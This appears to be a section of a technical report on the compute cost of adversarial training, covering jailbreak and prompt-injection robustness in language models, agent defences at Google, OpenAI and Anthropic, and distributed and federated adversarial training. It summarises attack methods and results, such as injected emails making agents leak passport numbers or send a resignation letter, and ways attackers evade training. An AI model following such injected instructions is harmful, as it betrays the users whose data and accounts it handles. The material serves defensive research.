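Most of the experiments above used language models with one to eight billion parameters and trained each model once, so they don't show whether a larger model needs more adversarial training or how often a developer has to repeat it. The best evidence on size comes from *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, in which Howe, McKenzie and colleagues ran the same attacks on models whose sizes differed by a factor of about 1,500.

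### Models, tasks and attacks

Most of their results come from Pythia, a family of ten open models all trained on the same 300 billion or so tokens. As classifiers, these models have between 7.6 million and 11.6 billion parameters. The researchers also used the newer Qwen2.5 family, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters.

They replaced each model's output layer with a classifier and fine-tuned the model on 20,000 examples of one task. Four of the tasks were to detect spam, tell positive film reviews from negative ones, pick the more helpful of two chatbot conversations, and pick the more harmless of two. The other two tasks were artificial ones, PasswordMatch (mentioned earlier) and WordLength, which asks which of two words is longer. An attack counted as a success only if it changed a correct answer to a wrong one, so mistakes the model made without an attack didn't count as a lack of robustness.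 A separate test, StrongREJECT, measured how often Qwen2.5 chat models answered harmful questions.

Each of the three attacks adds text to the prompt. RandomToken tries sets of ten random tokens until one set works or its budget runs out. GCG, the gradient-guided search described earlier, optimises ten tokens. BEAST builds a string of 25 tokens from left to right and keeps the seven best versions at each step.

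### Counting computation on both sides

A model with N parameters uses about 2NT FLOPs for a forward pass over T tokens and 4NT for a backward pass, by the usual estimate. This version of GCG tests 128 swaps per iteration, each with a forward pass. It also runs one forward and one backward pass to compute the gradient, so an iteration takes about 128 × 2NT + 6NT = 262NT FLOPs.

Adversarial training requires computation to search for attacks as well as to update the weights. In each round, Howe and colleagues attacked 200 examples, added the results to a pool, and trained on 1,000 examples from the pool and the clean data. The weight updates take 1,000 × 6NT = 6,000NT. With eight GCG iterations per example, the search takes 200 × 8 × 262NT ≈ 419,000NT, or about 70 times as much. The researchers raised the number of iterations to 64 during training because short attacks almost stopped working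 on the later models. At 64 iterations, the search takes about 560 times as much computation as the updates. Caching the unchanged start of each prompt can reduce the difference, but the search still takes most of the computation.

To compare models of different sizes, the researchers divided these totals by the computation used in pretraining. Pretraining a Pythia model with N parameters takes 6N × 300 billion = 1.8 × 10¹²N FLOPs. Running GCG for 128 iterations on a 500-token prompt takes about 1.7 × 10⁷N FLOPs, or nine millionths of the pretraining computation. N cancels out, so a given number of iterations takes the same share of pretraining computation at every model size.

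### Size alone is an unreliable defence

Without adversarial training, larger models were sometimes more robust. On film reviews, the GCG attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, however, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one with 124 million, and size made no difference on WordLength. The Qwen2.5 classifiers gave similarly mixed results. Larger models did consistently better on StrongREJECT, probably because the chat models tested there had already gone through safety training.

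More computation helped the attacker much more predictably. The fitted relationship was

ρ / (1 − ρ) = 10^b · κ^a

where ρ is the attack success rate, κ is the attacker's computation, and a and b depend on the model and the task. If a is 0.5, for example, an attacker who uses four times as much computation doubles the odds of success. Larger models usually had a smaller a, which means that extra computation helped the attacker less.

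### Larger models need fewer examples but more computation

Adversarial training made models of every size more robust. On several tasks, five rounds reduced attack success from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5%. Accuracy on unaltered text usually stayed the same or improved, whereas most image classifiers lose accuracy on unaltered images. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness, but they used more computation in total because each round took much more.

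Training against GCG also protected models of all sizes against BEAST. The GCG attacks used in training put their tokens at the end of the prompt. When GCG instead inserted them 90% of the way through, large models kept most of their robustness, while small ones improved slowly or stopped improving. When GCG put them at the beginning, the training didn't reliably protect models of any size. An attacker may therefore need only a small change to get around the training.

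Howe and colleagues also compared the computation used for adversarial training with the computation an attacker then needed for a 2% success rate on a single input. When attack computation was plotted against training computation on logarithmic axes, the slope was below 1 for every model. With a slope of 0.5, for instance, doubling the training computation would raise the computation the attacker needed by only 41%, so an attacker who also doubled their computation would exceed the 2% success rate.

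Larger models shifted this balance towards the defender. If the trend continued, attacking a large enough model could eventually take more computation than defending it, but none of the tested models reached that point. The trend also depends on how the defender finds attacks. The researchers point out that searching in embeddings or hidden layers, which takes less computation, could improve the defender's position.

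### How the bill grows with size

Canale's *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* used the same data to estimate how defence computation grows with model size. It is a single-author preprint from October 2026, but Canale registered the method and decision rule before looking at the results, which makes it harder to choose a favourable analysis afterwards.

The estimate counts all defence computation until GCG's success rate falls to 10% or less and remains there at the next saved model. Accuracy on clean text must also stay within two percentage points of its starting value. The main analysis covers spam detection with eight Pythia models of 7.6 million to 2.6 billion parameters, each trained twice. All 16 runs reached the target, and the computation needed grew as N^0.60, where N is the number of parameters, with a 95% interval of 0.42 to 0.78 for the exponent.

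A model ten times larger would therefore need about four times as much computation for defence (10^0.60 ≈ 4). Its pretraining takes ten times as much computation, so defence computation as a share of pretraining computation falls to about 40% of its previous value. The ends of the exponent's interval give factors of 2.6 and 6.0. From the smallest model to the largest, parameters increase about 340-fold and defence computation about 33-fold, while defence falls from about 0.3% of pretraining computation to 0.03%.

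The number of training examples explains most of this. It falls as N^−0.42, where N is model size, so a model ten times larger needs 38% as many examples. Each example takes about ten times the computation, so the total rises almost fourfold (0.38 × 10). Howe and colleagues' finding that larger models are less compute-efficient is compatible with Canale's, because Howe's concerns total computation and Canale's concerns that total as a share of pretraining computation.

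These shares are tiny compared with the increase for image classifiers, where adversarial training takes nine times as much computation as standard training. Training for the image classifiers included a search for attacks throughout, but training for the language models included one only in a short stage after pretraining.

The other tasks also gave exponents below 1:

| Task | Exponent (95% interval) | Defence computation for a model ten times larger |
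|---|---:|---:|
| Spam | 0.60 (0.42–0.78) | 4.0 times |
| Film reviews | 0.35 (0.15–0.54) | 2.2 times |
| PasswordMatch | 0.40 (0.24–0.55) | 2.5 times |
| WordLength | 0.49 (0.19–0.78) | 3.1 times |

Moving the spam target to 5% or 20%, or testing with a shorter attack, gave exponents between 0.47 and 0.58, so the result doesn't depend much on those choices. A more serious weakness is that the training recipe changed with model size. Howe and colleagues trained the smallest model for 60 rounds and the largest for five, to use similar amounts of computation on each, and attack strength rose more slowly in the longer runs. Small models may therefore have used more computation than they needed, which would make the growth with size look too slow. The four smallest models had the same recipe and gave an exponent of 0.25, but the interval, from −0.37 to 0.87, is too wide to show whether the changing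 recipe distorted the result. The exponent also appeared to rise with model size, though this trend was just short of statistical significance.

The models in the main analysis were safe only against the family of attacks they were trained on. After training on the weaker RandomToken attack, no model of any size brought GCG's success rate down to 10% with any measured amount of computation. The lowest rates were between 15% and 35%. A developer who trains on a weak attack to save computation may never reach the 10% target, however long the training lasts.

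These results are for classifiers. A chatbot with 260 billion parameters would be 100 times larger than the largest model in the fit, and it writes open-ended replies instead of choosing a label. If the 0.03% figure held for such a model, retraining it every week for a year would add only about 1.6% to its pretraining computation. This estimate is probably optimistic, because attacks on systems already in use are harder to find and keep changing.

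### Training again when new attacks appear

Developers have described this cycle most openly for agents, which are language models that can read a user's email, browse websites and take actions. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read. An email might contain an instruction to forward the user's private messages, and the agent may follow it because it doesn't reliably distinguish the user's instructions from text it has retrieved.

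Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, explain how Google DeepMind trained Gemini 2.5 against such attacks:

1. They generated a wide range of conversations in which the model used tools and had access to invented private data.
2. Three automated attacks searched for injections that made the model leak the data. A fourth used these as a starting point to write many thousands more.
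3. For each successful injection, the researchers added a warning to the prompt to get a safe reply, and a separate model filtered out replies that still followed the attacker.
4. They fine-tuned the model on the safe replies and also trained it against attacks with reinforcement learning, which rewards good behaviour instead of supplying an answer to copy.

They then ran new attack searches against the finished model. TAP and Actor Critic write injections in ordinary language, while Beam Search looks for strings of random tokens. The table shows the attacks' success rates at stealing a passport number through an email tool, which was in the training data, and a calendar tool, which wasn't.

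| Attack | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

The average drop was 47 percentage points, with no noticeable loss of general ability. But TAP attacks through the calendar still succeeded almost every time. TAP found its best injections for Gemini 2.5 with fewer queries, 2,160 for each tool compared with 2,700 and 4,320 for Gemini 2.0. Creating a highly successful injection against the undefended Gemini 2.0 Flash had cost less than $10.

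Shi and colleagues suspect that Gemini 2.5's greater ability made it more vulnerable to attacks in ordinary language, since a model that follows instructions better may also follow an attacker's instructions better. Each new generation of a model may therefore need fresh adversarial training even if attackers learn nothing new.

A much simpler defence did better in the calendar test. Adding a warning after the retrieved text not to reveal private information reduced TAP's success rate on Gemini 2.0 to 10.8%. With the same warning, TAP's success rate on the adversarially trained Gemini 2.5 was 6.2%. The warning adds only a few tokens per request, but it could also stop the agent from sharing information when the user wants it to.

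OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a similar loop for a browser agent. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train a language model to write injections. Before finalizing an injection, this attacker can test it in a simulator, read a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions, and revise the text. In one case, it planted an email that made the agent send the user's resignation letter when the user had asked for an out-of-office reply. OpenAI trains new versions of the agent on the successful attacks and had already released one to all Atlas users.

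This search is likely to take far more computation than an attack on a classifier. GCG needs a forward pass to test a candidate, but some of OpenAI's attacks take tens or hundreds of agent steps, and the attacker also needs training. OpenAI doesn't report success rates or costs, so outsiders can't tell how much protection each cycle adds.

### Measured progress and outdated tests

Anthropic has published how often attacks succeed against its browser agent. Willison (2025) reported that 23.6% of attacks succeeded against an early version in its autonomous mode, and that new safeguards reduced this to 11.2%, which he still called catastrophic. Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4.5 with reinforcement learning on web pages that contained injections, and reported a rate of about 1%, which it said was still a meaningful risk. For Opus 4.8 with its accompanying safeguards, Anthropic reported less than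 0.08% in an internal test that combined known attack techniques. In 2026, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios.

These numbers show progress, but they come from different tests and partly reflect safeguards outside the model, so they don't show how much of it is due to retraining. Some of the tests are also old. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available*, no attack in the evaluation first developed for the pilot version succeeded against three of Anthropic's 2026 models, even without the additional detection software. Such a test shows that the known weaknesses are gone, but provides little evidence about new ones.

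When Shi and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 on 1,799 prompts with injections written for Gemini 2.0, the success rate fell from 92% to 18%. That result makes the model look far safer than the new searches in the table above do. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) recounts how independent researchers have repeatedly broken defences, including those trained into the model, by adapting their attacks to them, even where the original tests found almost no failures.

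Attacks also succeed more often when the attacker can make more attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan in which strong attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, ten would succeed 38% of the time and 100 more than 99% of the time. Some targets must therefore be much harder to attack than others, but a persistent attacker still succeeds against most of them. The Decoder also reports that the attack success rate on a Gray Swan test with 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5.

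### Raising the attacker's cost

OpenAI expects that nobody will ever fully solve prompt injection and aims to make attacks require steadily more effort. This is a familiar goal in computer security, where engineers judge a system by how hard it is to break. Ehghaghi and colleagues apply the idea to language models by counting the attacker's FLOPs, including those of any model that helps write the attack. Their main measure is the average computation per request that an attack needs to succeed on half of the harmful requests.

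The table shows the compute for three attacks, in trillions of FLOPs, on three Qwen2.5 chat models with requests from HarmBench. The attacks are GCG, the rewriting attack PAIR, and JailBroken, which inserts the request into ready-made templates such as a role-play. Each attack had up to ten attempts.

| Model size | GCG | PAIR | JailBroken |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.5 billion | 20.0 | 15.5 | 8.2 |
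| 3 billion | 173.7 | 33.9 | 13.4 |
| 7 billion | 399.7 | 38.9 | 22.8 |

With GCG, the largest model appears 20 times harder to attack than the smallest, mostly because it is about 15 times larger and takes more compute to run, not because the search is harder. With the templates, it appears only 2.8 times harder to attack, and they still succeeded on 94% of requests within ten attempts.

The absolute figures are uncertain. The formulas include an eight-billion-parameter model that judges each reply. At the stated input lengths, one judgement should take at least 29 trillion FLOPs, which is more than the reported total for JailBroken on any of the three models. Correcting this discrepancy would probably narrow the differences between the attacks without changing their order.

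An attacker can choose the method that needs the least computation, so a defence that raises the computation for only one attack achieves little. Ehghaghi and colleagues tested three attacks, PAIR, JailBroken and GCG, on the four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and a version with extra safety training. The training raised the computation for PAIR from 31.3 to 44.8 trillion FLOPs, but for JailBroken, which needed the least of the three, it rose only from 21.2 to 24.5 trillion. The training also made the model more vulnerable to GCG, whose success rate after ten steps rose from 36% to 67%, probably because the safety training used attacks in natural language, which look very different from GCG's strings of tokens.

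Later training can also undo earlier gains. In Tulu 3, an open model released after each stage of training, the computation the JailBroken attack needed fell from 52.4 trillion FLOPs after the first stage of instruction training to 40.9 trillion after the second and 25.7 trillion after the third. A developer who fine-tunes a model for another purpose may therefore have to test it again and repeat the adversarial training.

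Making attacks more expensive is a more realistic goal than preventing every attack, but only if the increase is large compared with what the attacker stands to gain. All the attacks in this comparison needed little computation. A full GCG run against 200 requests took three to ten hours on one GPU, or at most three minutes per request. Ehghaghi and colleagues didn't test attacks adapted to a particular defence, which might need even less computation.

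FLOPs per request also don't account for attackers reusing their work. GCG strings optimised on the smallest Qwen2.5 model worked on 15% of requests to an eight-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, so an attacker can do part of the search on a model that takes much less computation to run. In the Gemini tests, a single injection could work across many users' conversations. If an attacker spends $10 finding one injection and sends it to 1,000 people, the search costs one cent per target, and doubling the search cost would add one cent per target.

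## Distributed adversarial training inside one organisation

A developer who has to repeat adversarial training for each new attack can shorten each run by spreading it over many machines. If one organisation owns the machines and the data, the machines can exchange gradients at every step, but the exchange also takes time.

### One training step on many machines

In 2022, Zhang and colleagues tested this approach on ImageNet with distributed adversarial training (DAT), the data-parallel procedure introduced earlier. Each of M machines, called workers, uses PGD or FGSM to attack its own images, then computes a gradient on the altered images. The workers average their gradients and all apply the same update. To reduce communication, each worker can compress its gradient before sending it, and a central server, if there is one, can compress the average before sending it back.

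The workers communicate once per update, no matter how many steps the attack search takes. Each worker sends one number per model parameter, so the amount of data depends on the size of the model and not on the attack.

### Fewer updates, and a separate step size for each layer

Zhang and colleagues gave each node, a computer with six GPUs, a batch of 512 images. ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images, so one node makes about 2,500 updates per epoch. Six nodes process 3,072 images per update and make only about 417 updates per epoch. Over 30 epochs, the total falls from about 75,000 updates to 12,500. Each update uses a more accurate average gradient, but the model has fewer chances to improve.

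One remedy is to make each update larger. With a single learning rate for the whole network, however, the layer that changes most relative to its size limits how far all the others can move. DAT therefore scales the step for each layer i:

θᵢ ← θᵢ − η · τ(‖θᵢ‖) · uᵢ / ‖uᵢ‖

Here θᵢ is the layer's weights, uᵢ is the change the optimiser proposes and η is the learning rate. The bars denote size, calculated as the square root of the sum of squares. The function τ returns the size of the weights, limited to a range that was 0 to 10 in the experiments. Dividing by ‖uᵢ‖ cancels the size of the proposed change, so below the upper limit each layer moves by a fraction η of its own size.

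For example, two layers might both have weights of size 5, with proposed changes of size 0.01 and 2. An ordinary update with a learning rate of 0.1 moves the first layer's weights by 0.001, or 0.02% of their size, and the second's by 0.2, or 4%. The layerwise rule with η = 0.02 moves both by 0.1, or 2%.

Other researchers had developed this rule for ordinary training with large batches. It was unclear whether the rule would also work when every update depends on a new search for adversarial examples.

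### Accuracy on ImageNet

Zhang and colleagues trained ResNet-50 with a perturbation budget of 2/255, using either four PGD steps or one FGSM step. They tested the models with ten-step PGD and AutoAttack, and averaged the results over three runs.

| Attack in training | Nodes | Layerwise rates | Clean accuracy | Accuracy against PGD | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---:|---|---:|---:|---:|
| PGD | 1 | No | 62.70% | 40.38% | 37.46% |
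| PGD | 6 | No | 57.09% | 34.02% | 30.98% |
| PGD | 6 | Yes | 63.75% | 38.45% | 36.04% |
| FGSM | 1 | No | 58.99% | 40.78% | 37.18% |
| FGSM | 6 | No | 55.04% | 35.03% | 32.16% |
| FGSM | 6 | Yes | 58.02% | 40.27% | 36.02% |

Spreading PGD training over six nodes without other changes reduced robust accuracy by 6.4 points. Layerwise learning rates recovered 4.4 of those points and raised clean accuracy slightly above the one-node result. Zhang and colleagues describe DAT as matching or beating the best robust accuracies, but in this comparison its robust accuracy was 1.9 points lower than with training on one node. Robust accuracy varied by only about half a point between PGD runs, so the difference is probably real. The difference with FGSM was smaller but measured less precisely, because those runs varied by about 1.5 points.

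The learning-rate schedule also had to change. Fast adversarial training often uses a cyclic schedule, which raises the rate and then lowers it during the run. This worked much worse with large batches because there were too few updates to complete the cycle properly. Zhang and colleagues instead lowered the rate at fixed points and stopped training early.

More data can make up for some of the lost updates. In another experiment, they trained a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 and 500,000 unlabelled images, using 12 machines and a total batch of 1,536. The model reached 58.35% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 59.53% for the small-batch version on RobustBench.

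Extra machines also allow more work on each image. Some defences add random noise to many copies of an input and take a majority vote, which can prove that no small change will alter the answer. Raising the number of noisy copies per training image from two to 20 only slightly increased the share of CIFAR-10 images with a correct answer proven to withstand changes of overall size up to 0.15, from 76.2% to 78.4%.

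### Where the time goes

The next table splits the time for one epoch into computation and communication. The nodes communicated over ordinary Ethernet at one gigabit per second.

| Attack in training | Nodes | Computation, seconds | Communication, seconds | Total, seconds |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| PGD, 4 steps | 1 | 6,022 | – | 6,022 |
| PGD, 4 steps | 6 | 1,062 | 898 | 1,960 |
| FGSM, 1 step | 1 | 1,544 | – | 1,544 |
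| FGSM, 1 step | 6 | 250 | 859 | 1,109 |

PGD training ran 3.1 times faster on six nodes than on one. Without the time spent on communication, it would have run 5.67 times faster, close to the ideal of six. The full 30 epochs take about 50 hours on one node and 16 on six, but the developer pays for about 590 GPU hours instead of 300.

The delay is about what one would expect from the connection speed. ResNet-50 has around 25.6 million parameters, so its gradient takes up about 100 megabytes. In an efficient all-reduce among six nodes, each node sends about 1.7 times that amount, which takes at least 1.4 seconds at one gigabit per second. The measured time was about 2.2 seconds per update.

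This also explains why the nodes didn't divide a batch of 512 among themselves and keep all 2,500 updates per epoch. At 2.2 seconds each, the exchanges would have taken about 5,400 seconds, on top of roughly 1,000 for computation, making six nodes slower than one. Large batches reduce communication because they reduce the number of updates, so the accuracy problem and the time problem are connected.

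A one-step attack needs much less computation, but the gradients the nodes exchange are just as large. Communication therefore takes 77% of the epoch time on six nodes, and six times the hardware makes training only 1.4 times as fast.

On this network, shortening the attack search sped up training more than adding machines did. One node training with FGSM finished an epoch in 1,544 seconds, faster than six nodes training with PGD. It used about an eighth of the GPU time and produced a slightly more robust model. However, clean accuracy was almost five points lower, and training with FGSM risked catastrophic overfitting.

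Zhang and colleagues repeated the six-node runs on a computing cluster with high-speed links within and between nodes, and communication fell to 15 seconds per epoch. They don't give total times for these runs, but if computation took as long as before, a PGD epoch would take about 1,077 seconds and an FGSM epoch about 265. The speedups over one node would then be 5.6 and 5.8, and the PGD run would use only about 7% more GPU time. Large developers normally train on clusters with fast links, so the Ethernet results are more relevant to a small laboratory with a few ordinary servers.

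### Longer attacks and earlier large runs

Researchers had run adversarial training on ImageNet across many machines before DAT, usually with longer attacks. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, were the first to apply PGD training at this scale. They used 53 workers with 32 images each. Fifty contributed gradients to each update, and the other three were backups so that a slow or failed machine would not hold up the rest.

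The 128-GPU model mentioned earlier comes from *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2018). Training used 30 attack steps and a batch of 4,096, and took about 38 hours for ResNet-101 and 52 hours for ResNet-152, or roughly 4,900 and 6,700 GPU-hours. The ResNet-152 had 52.5% accuracy against ten-step PGD with a budget of 16/255, and 39.2% against 2,000 steps. These accuracies look high next to others in this report because the attacker had to make the model predict one randomly chosen wrong class, which is harder than causing an error of any kind.

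With 30 attack steps, the machines compute for longer between exchanges of gradients, so communication takes up a smaller share of the training time. By the finer count of passes, a training step with 30 attack steps takes 5.7 times as much computation as one with four. If Zhang and colleagues had used 30 steps on their slow network, six nodes would have been about 4.9 times faster than one, instead of 3.1 times. However, the six-node run would have taken more than three times as long as it did.

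Xie and colleagues also trained without layerwise rates, using a standard recipe for large batches. Their 110 epochs gave them about 34,000 updates, nearly three times as many as DAT had on six nodes. Zhang and colleagues compared DAT with this recipe, using one-step attacks and the same number of epochs for both, and found that DAT lost less accuracy as they added nodes. Layerwise rates are therefore most useful to a developer who can't run more epochs.

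A more elaborate attack search uses up the time saved by extra machines. *Instance adaptive adversarial training* (2019) describes a similar setup that also chooses a perturbation budget for each training image, using a ten-step attack. ResNet-152 took 94 hours to train on 128 GPUs, compared with 52 hours for Xie and colleagues, even though the attack search used 16-bit numbers to save time.

### Compressing the gradients

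A developer with a slow network could use DAT's compression to send less data. It sends the overall size of the gradient once and then, for each entry, a sign and one of 2ᵇ levels, where b is the number of bits. It rounds each entry at random so that the average is correct. With two bits, the levels are a quarter apart, so an entry equal to 0.3 of the overall size becomes 0.25 with probability 0.8 and 0.5 with probability 0.2, which averages 0.3.

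The table shows the effect on PGD training with six nodes. The data column gives the total sent per update.

| Compression | Data, megabytes | Communication per epoch, seconds | Clean accuracy | Accuracy against PGD |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None (32 bits) | 2,924 | 898 | 63.75% | 38.45% |
| 16 bits | 1,462 | 850 | 61.77% | 38.40% |
| 8 bits | 731 | 592 | 56.53% | 37.90% |
| 8 bits, in both directions | 244 | 1,091 | 53.09% | 34.59% |

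Zhang and colleagues point out that 8-bit compression lowers robust accuracy by only 0.55 points, but it lowers clean accuracy by 7.2 points, more than the whole loss from spreading training over six nodes without layerwise learning rates. Compression reduces the data sent to a quarter, but communication still takes two-thirds as long as before, so an epoch becomes about 16% shorter.

Compressing in both directions sent the least data but took the longest, probably because all the gradients had to pass through a central server. FGSM training was more sensitive, losing 7.9 points of clean accuracy and 3.9 points of robust accuracy with 8-bit compression. In these experiments compression was a poor trade-off, especially compared with the fast links, which saved far more time and changed clean accuracy by less than half a point.

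### What the convergence theorem covers

Zhang and colleagues also prove that DAT converges, in the sense that the gradient of the robust loss becomes small. After T updates, its average squared size is at most of the order of

1/√T + σ/√(MB) + min(d/4ᵇ, √d/2ᵇ) + e

The first term shrinks with more updates. The second shrinks as the total batch size MB grows, where B is the batch size per worker, and its σ measures how much the gradient varies between training examples. The third is the error from compressing d parameters to b bits each. The last, e, measures how far the attack search falls short of the worst perturbation.

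With a fixed number of epochs, six workers make a sixth as many updates as one, so the first term grows by a factor of √6 ≈ 2.4 and the second shrinks by the same factor. Adding workers therefore helps only while the variation between examples is the larger problem.

For ResNet-50, the compression term rises from about 0.006 with 16 bits to 20 with 8. Measured accuracy fell far less than one might expect from this increase, because the theorem allows for the worst case. Only a better attack search reduces the last term, however many machines are used.

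The proof assumes that the loss is strongly concave in the perturbation, meaning it curves downwards like a dome and has a single peak. This is false even for the two-input classifier at the start of this report. Its usual training loss, log(1 + e^(−score)) for a "yes" example, curves upwards when a perturbation changes the score. Networks built from ReLU units, such as ResNet-50, behave like a linear classifier within each of many small regions, so their loss doesn't curve downwards there either. Mądry and colleagues' 100,000 PGD runs also ended at different points, but they would all have reached the same one if the loss were shaped as the proof assumes.

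Zhang and colleagues suggest that a penalty on large perturbations could make the assumption hold, but the PGD and FGSM attacks in their experiments have no such penalty. The bound in the formal version of the theorem is also infinite for these experiments, because it divides by the lower limit of τ, which was zero.

Convergence doesn't seem to depend on the dome assumption. *Decentralized Adversarial Training over Graphs* (Cao, Rizk and colleagues, 2023) proves a similar result without it, for machines that average their weights with their neighbours. If every machine averages equally with all the others, the method becomes ordinary data-parallel training, so the proof covers that case too, but it doesn't cover layerwise learning rates or compression. It guarantees that training ends near a point where the loss is almost flat, with an error that grows with the learning rate and the square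 of the perturbation budget. Neither theorem predicts robust accuracy, and the evidence that DAT works comes from the experiments.

### Overlapping the attack search with the update

Each update still has to wait for the attack search, however many workers share a batch. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Concurrent Adversarial Learning for Large-Batch Training*, avoid this wait by searching with weights that are one update out of date. While some processors update the model on the current batch, others use the weights from before that update to find adversarial examples for the next batch, so the examples are ready when the next update begins.

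Liu and colleagues prove that the best perturbation for the old weights lies close to the best one for the new weights. The upper bound on the distance between them grows in proportion to the learning rate and to the delay, counted in updates. The proof also relies on strong concavity.

In their tests with ResNet-50 on ImageNet, clean accuracy was the same with fresh and old weights at every batch size from about 1,000 to 96,000. With plenty of processors and a batch of about 2,000, the overlap raised the speed from 36.1 to 71.3 images per millisecond, close to the 75.7 of ordinary training. With a batch of about 32,000, total training time fell from 1,191 seconds to 677, compared with 622 for ordinary training. At 64,000, it fell from 592 seconds to 227, a 2.6-fold speedup. Something else must have differed between those two runs, because overlapping two equal computations can at most double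 the speed.

Liu and colleagues aimed to improve clean accuracy, not robustness. With ordinary training, clean accuracy fell from 76.9% at the smallest batch size to 74.3% at the largest, and adding adversarial examples raised the 74.3% to 75.3%. They didn't measure robust accuracy, so it is unclear whether adversarial examples generated from old weights protect a model as well as fresh ones.

The overlap saves less with a longer attack. Ten attack steps take as much computation as 20 forward passes and the update takes as much as three, so running them in parallel would shorten each training step by only 13%. To match the speed of ordinary training, about seven groups of machines would have to compute perturbations for seven future batches at once. Each batch's perturbations would then be based on weights about seven updates old, a much longer delay than Liu and colleagues tested.

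### Separate machines for the attack search

Running the search for attacks on separate machines suits language models. At the ratios of search to training in Howe and colleagues' experiments, keeping one training machine busy would take 70 to 560 similar machines searching.

The search machines would send back little data, because a successful attack is a short piece of text, whereas a gradient has an entry for every parameter. They would receive much more, since they need recent copies of the model. At two bytes per parameter, a model with seven billion parameters takes up 14 gigabytes. Sending it out less often saves time, but the machines would then be searching for attacks on an older version of the model.

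Some existing methods already accept long delays. R2D2 returns to stored attacks many weight updates later, and OpenAI's attacker for its browser agent works on a still longer cycle. But old attacks can become less effective, as most of the injections written for Gemini 2.0 did against Gemini 2.5, and a system that kept training on them would soon learn little. The best delay depends on how fast the model changes. A developer can check whether the delay is too long by testing stored attacks on the current weights before using them.

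### Training without a server

Cao and colleagues let the weights differ between machines, whereas in all the methods above every machine starts each update with the same weights. Each machine has its own model and its own share of the data, and exchanges weights only with a few neighbours. There is no server and no all-reduce, so no machine has to wait for data from the entire network.

They tested two versions. In "diffusion", each machine searches for attacks, updates its model, then replaces its weights with a weighted average of its own and its neighbours'. In "consensus", each machine averages the weights from the previous round, then updates that average using a gradient computed at its own weights before averaging.

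The experiments used networks of 30 machines for handwritten digits (MNIST) and 25 for CIFAR-10. The table gives average robust accuracy against multi-step attacks, with the budget in brackets. In the central version, a single model trains on all the data.

| Training method | MNIST, L∞ (0.3) | CIFAR-10, L2 (0.5) | CIFAR-10, L∞ (0.03) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Each machine alone | 75.4% | 33.6% | 15.9% |
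| Central | 90.1% | 55.0% | 30.5% |
| Consensus | 91.8% | 61.5% | 42.2% |
| Diffusion | 91.2% | 60.1% | 39.1% |

Cooperation predictably beats training alone on a twenty-fifth of the data. It also beats central training, which is harder to explain. Cao and colleagues suggest that small differences between the machines' models steer training towards flat regions of the loss, where slightly changing the weights barely changes the loss, and that models in these regions do better on new data. They did find flatter regions with the two networked methods.

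The central result may also be unusually poor. At 30.5%, it is well below the 43.1% that fast adversarial training averaged under AutoAttack in Pan and Yao's benchmark, which used a slightly larger budget but a different network. *On the Escaping Efficiency of Distributed Adversarial Training Algorithms* (2025) points to large batches as part of the reason, reporting that robust accuracy drops in large-batch training. It also reports that, with a budget of 8/255, the central method had a noticeably higher error on the training data, which flatness doesn't explain. The networked methods consistently found flatter solutions under mild attacks, but the paper concludes that flatness may not be the only factor under strong ones. A fair test would compare the networked methods with a central run that uses small batches or layerwise rates.

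The machines don't all have to run the same search. When half of the CIFAR-10 machines trained on clean images, which saves half of the search, consensus reached 29.3% accuracy against L∞ attacks instead of 42.2%. When half searched for L2 attacks and half for L∞ attacks, accuracy rose from 61.5% to 64.5% against L2 attacks but fell from 42.2% to 36.6% against L∞ attacks. This second arrangement covers both kinds of attack without making any machine search twice.

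## Federated adversarial training, and why uneven data weakens it

An organisation that owns all its machines can divide the data among them evenly. In federated adversarial training, the data stay with the clients that collected them, so one hospital may have mostly healthy scans and another mostly tumours. Researchers call such data non-IID, because they are not independent and identically distributed across clients. Uneven data make models less accurate even in ordinary federated training, and the search for adversarial examples makes the problem worse.

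### One communication round

Federated adversarial training adds an attack search to federated averaging. Each communication round has five steps:

1. The server sends the current weights to the clients taking part in the round.
2. Each client takes a batch of its own data and searches for adversarial examples against its local copy of the model, usually with PGD.
3. The client updates its copy on these examples, then takes the next batch and searches again, because the weights have changed.
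4. After a set number of passes through its data, or local epochs, the client returns its weights.
5. The server averages the returned weights, as in ordinary federated training.

Shah, Dube and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial training in communication constrained federated learning*, tested whether averaging works for robust models. They adversarially trained two copies of a network from the same starting weights, on similar samples of CIFAR-10. The averaged network had a lower loss than either copy on both clean and altered training images.

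In the main experiments, a client with 10,000 images and a batch size of 32 makes about 313 updates in one local epoch. It communicates only after the last one, which saves a lot of communication but lets the local models diverge during those updates.

### Federation moves the computation to the clients

The total computation is

R × K × E × n × A

where R is the number of rounds, K is the number of clients in each round, E is the number of local epochs, n is the number of examples per client and A is the attack multiplier. The unit is one ordinary training step on one example. For ten-step PGD, A is about 7.7 by the finer count used earlier.

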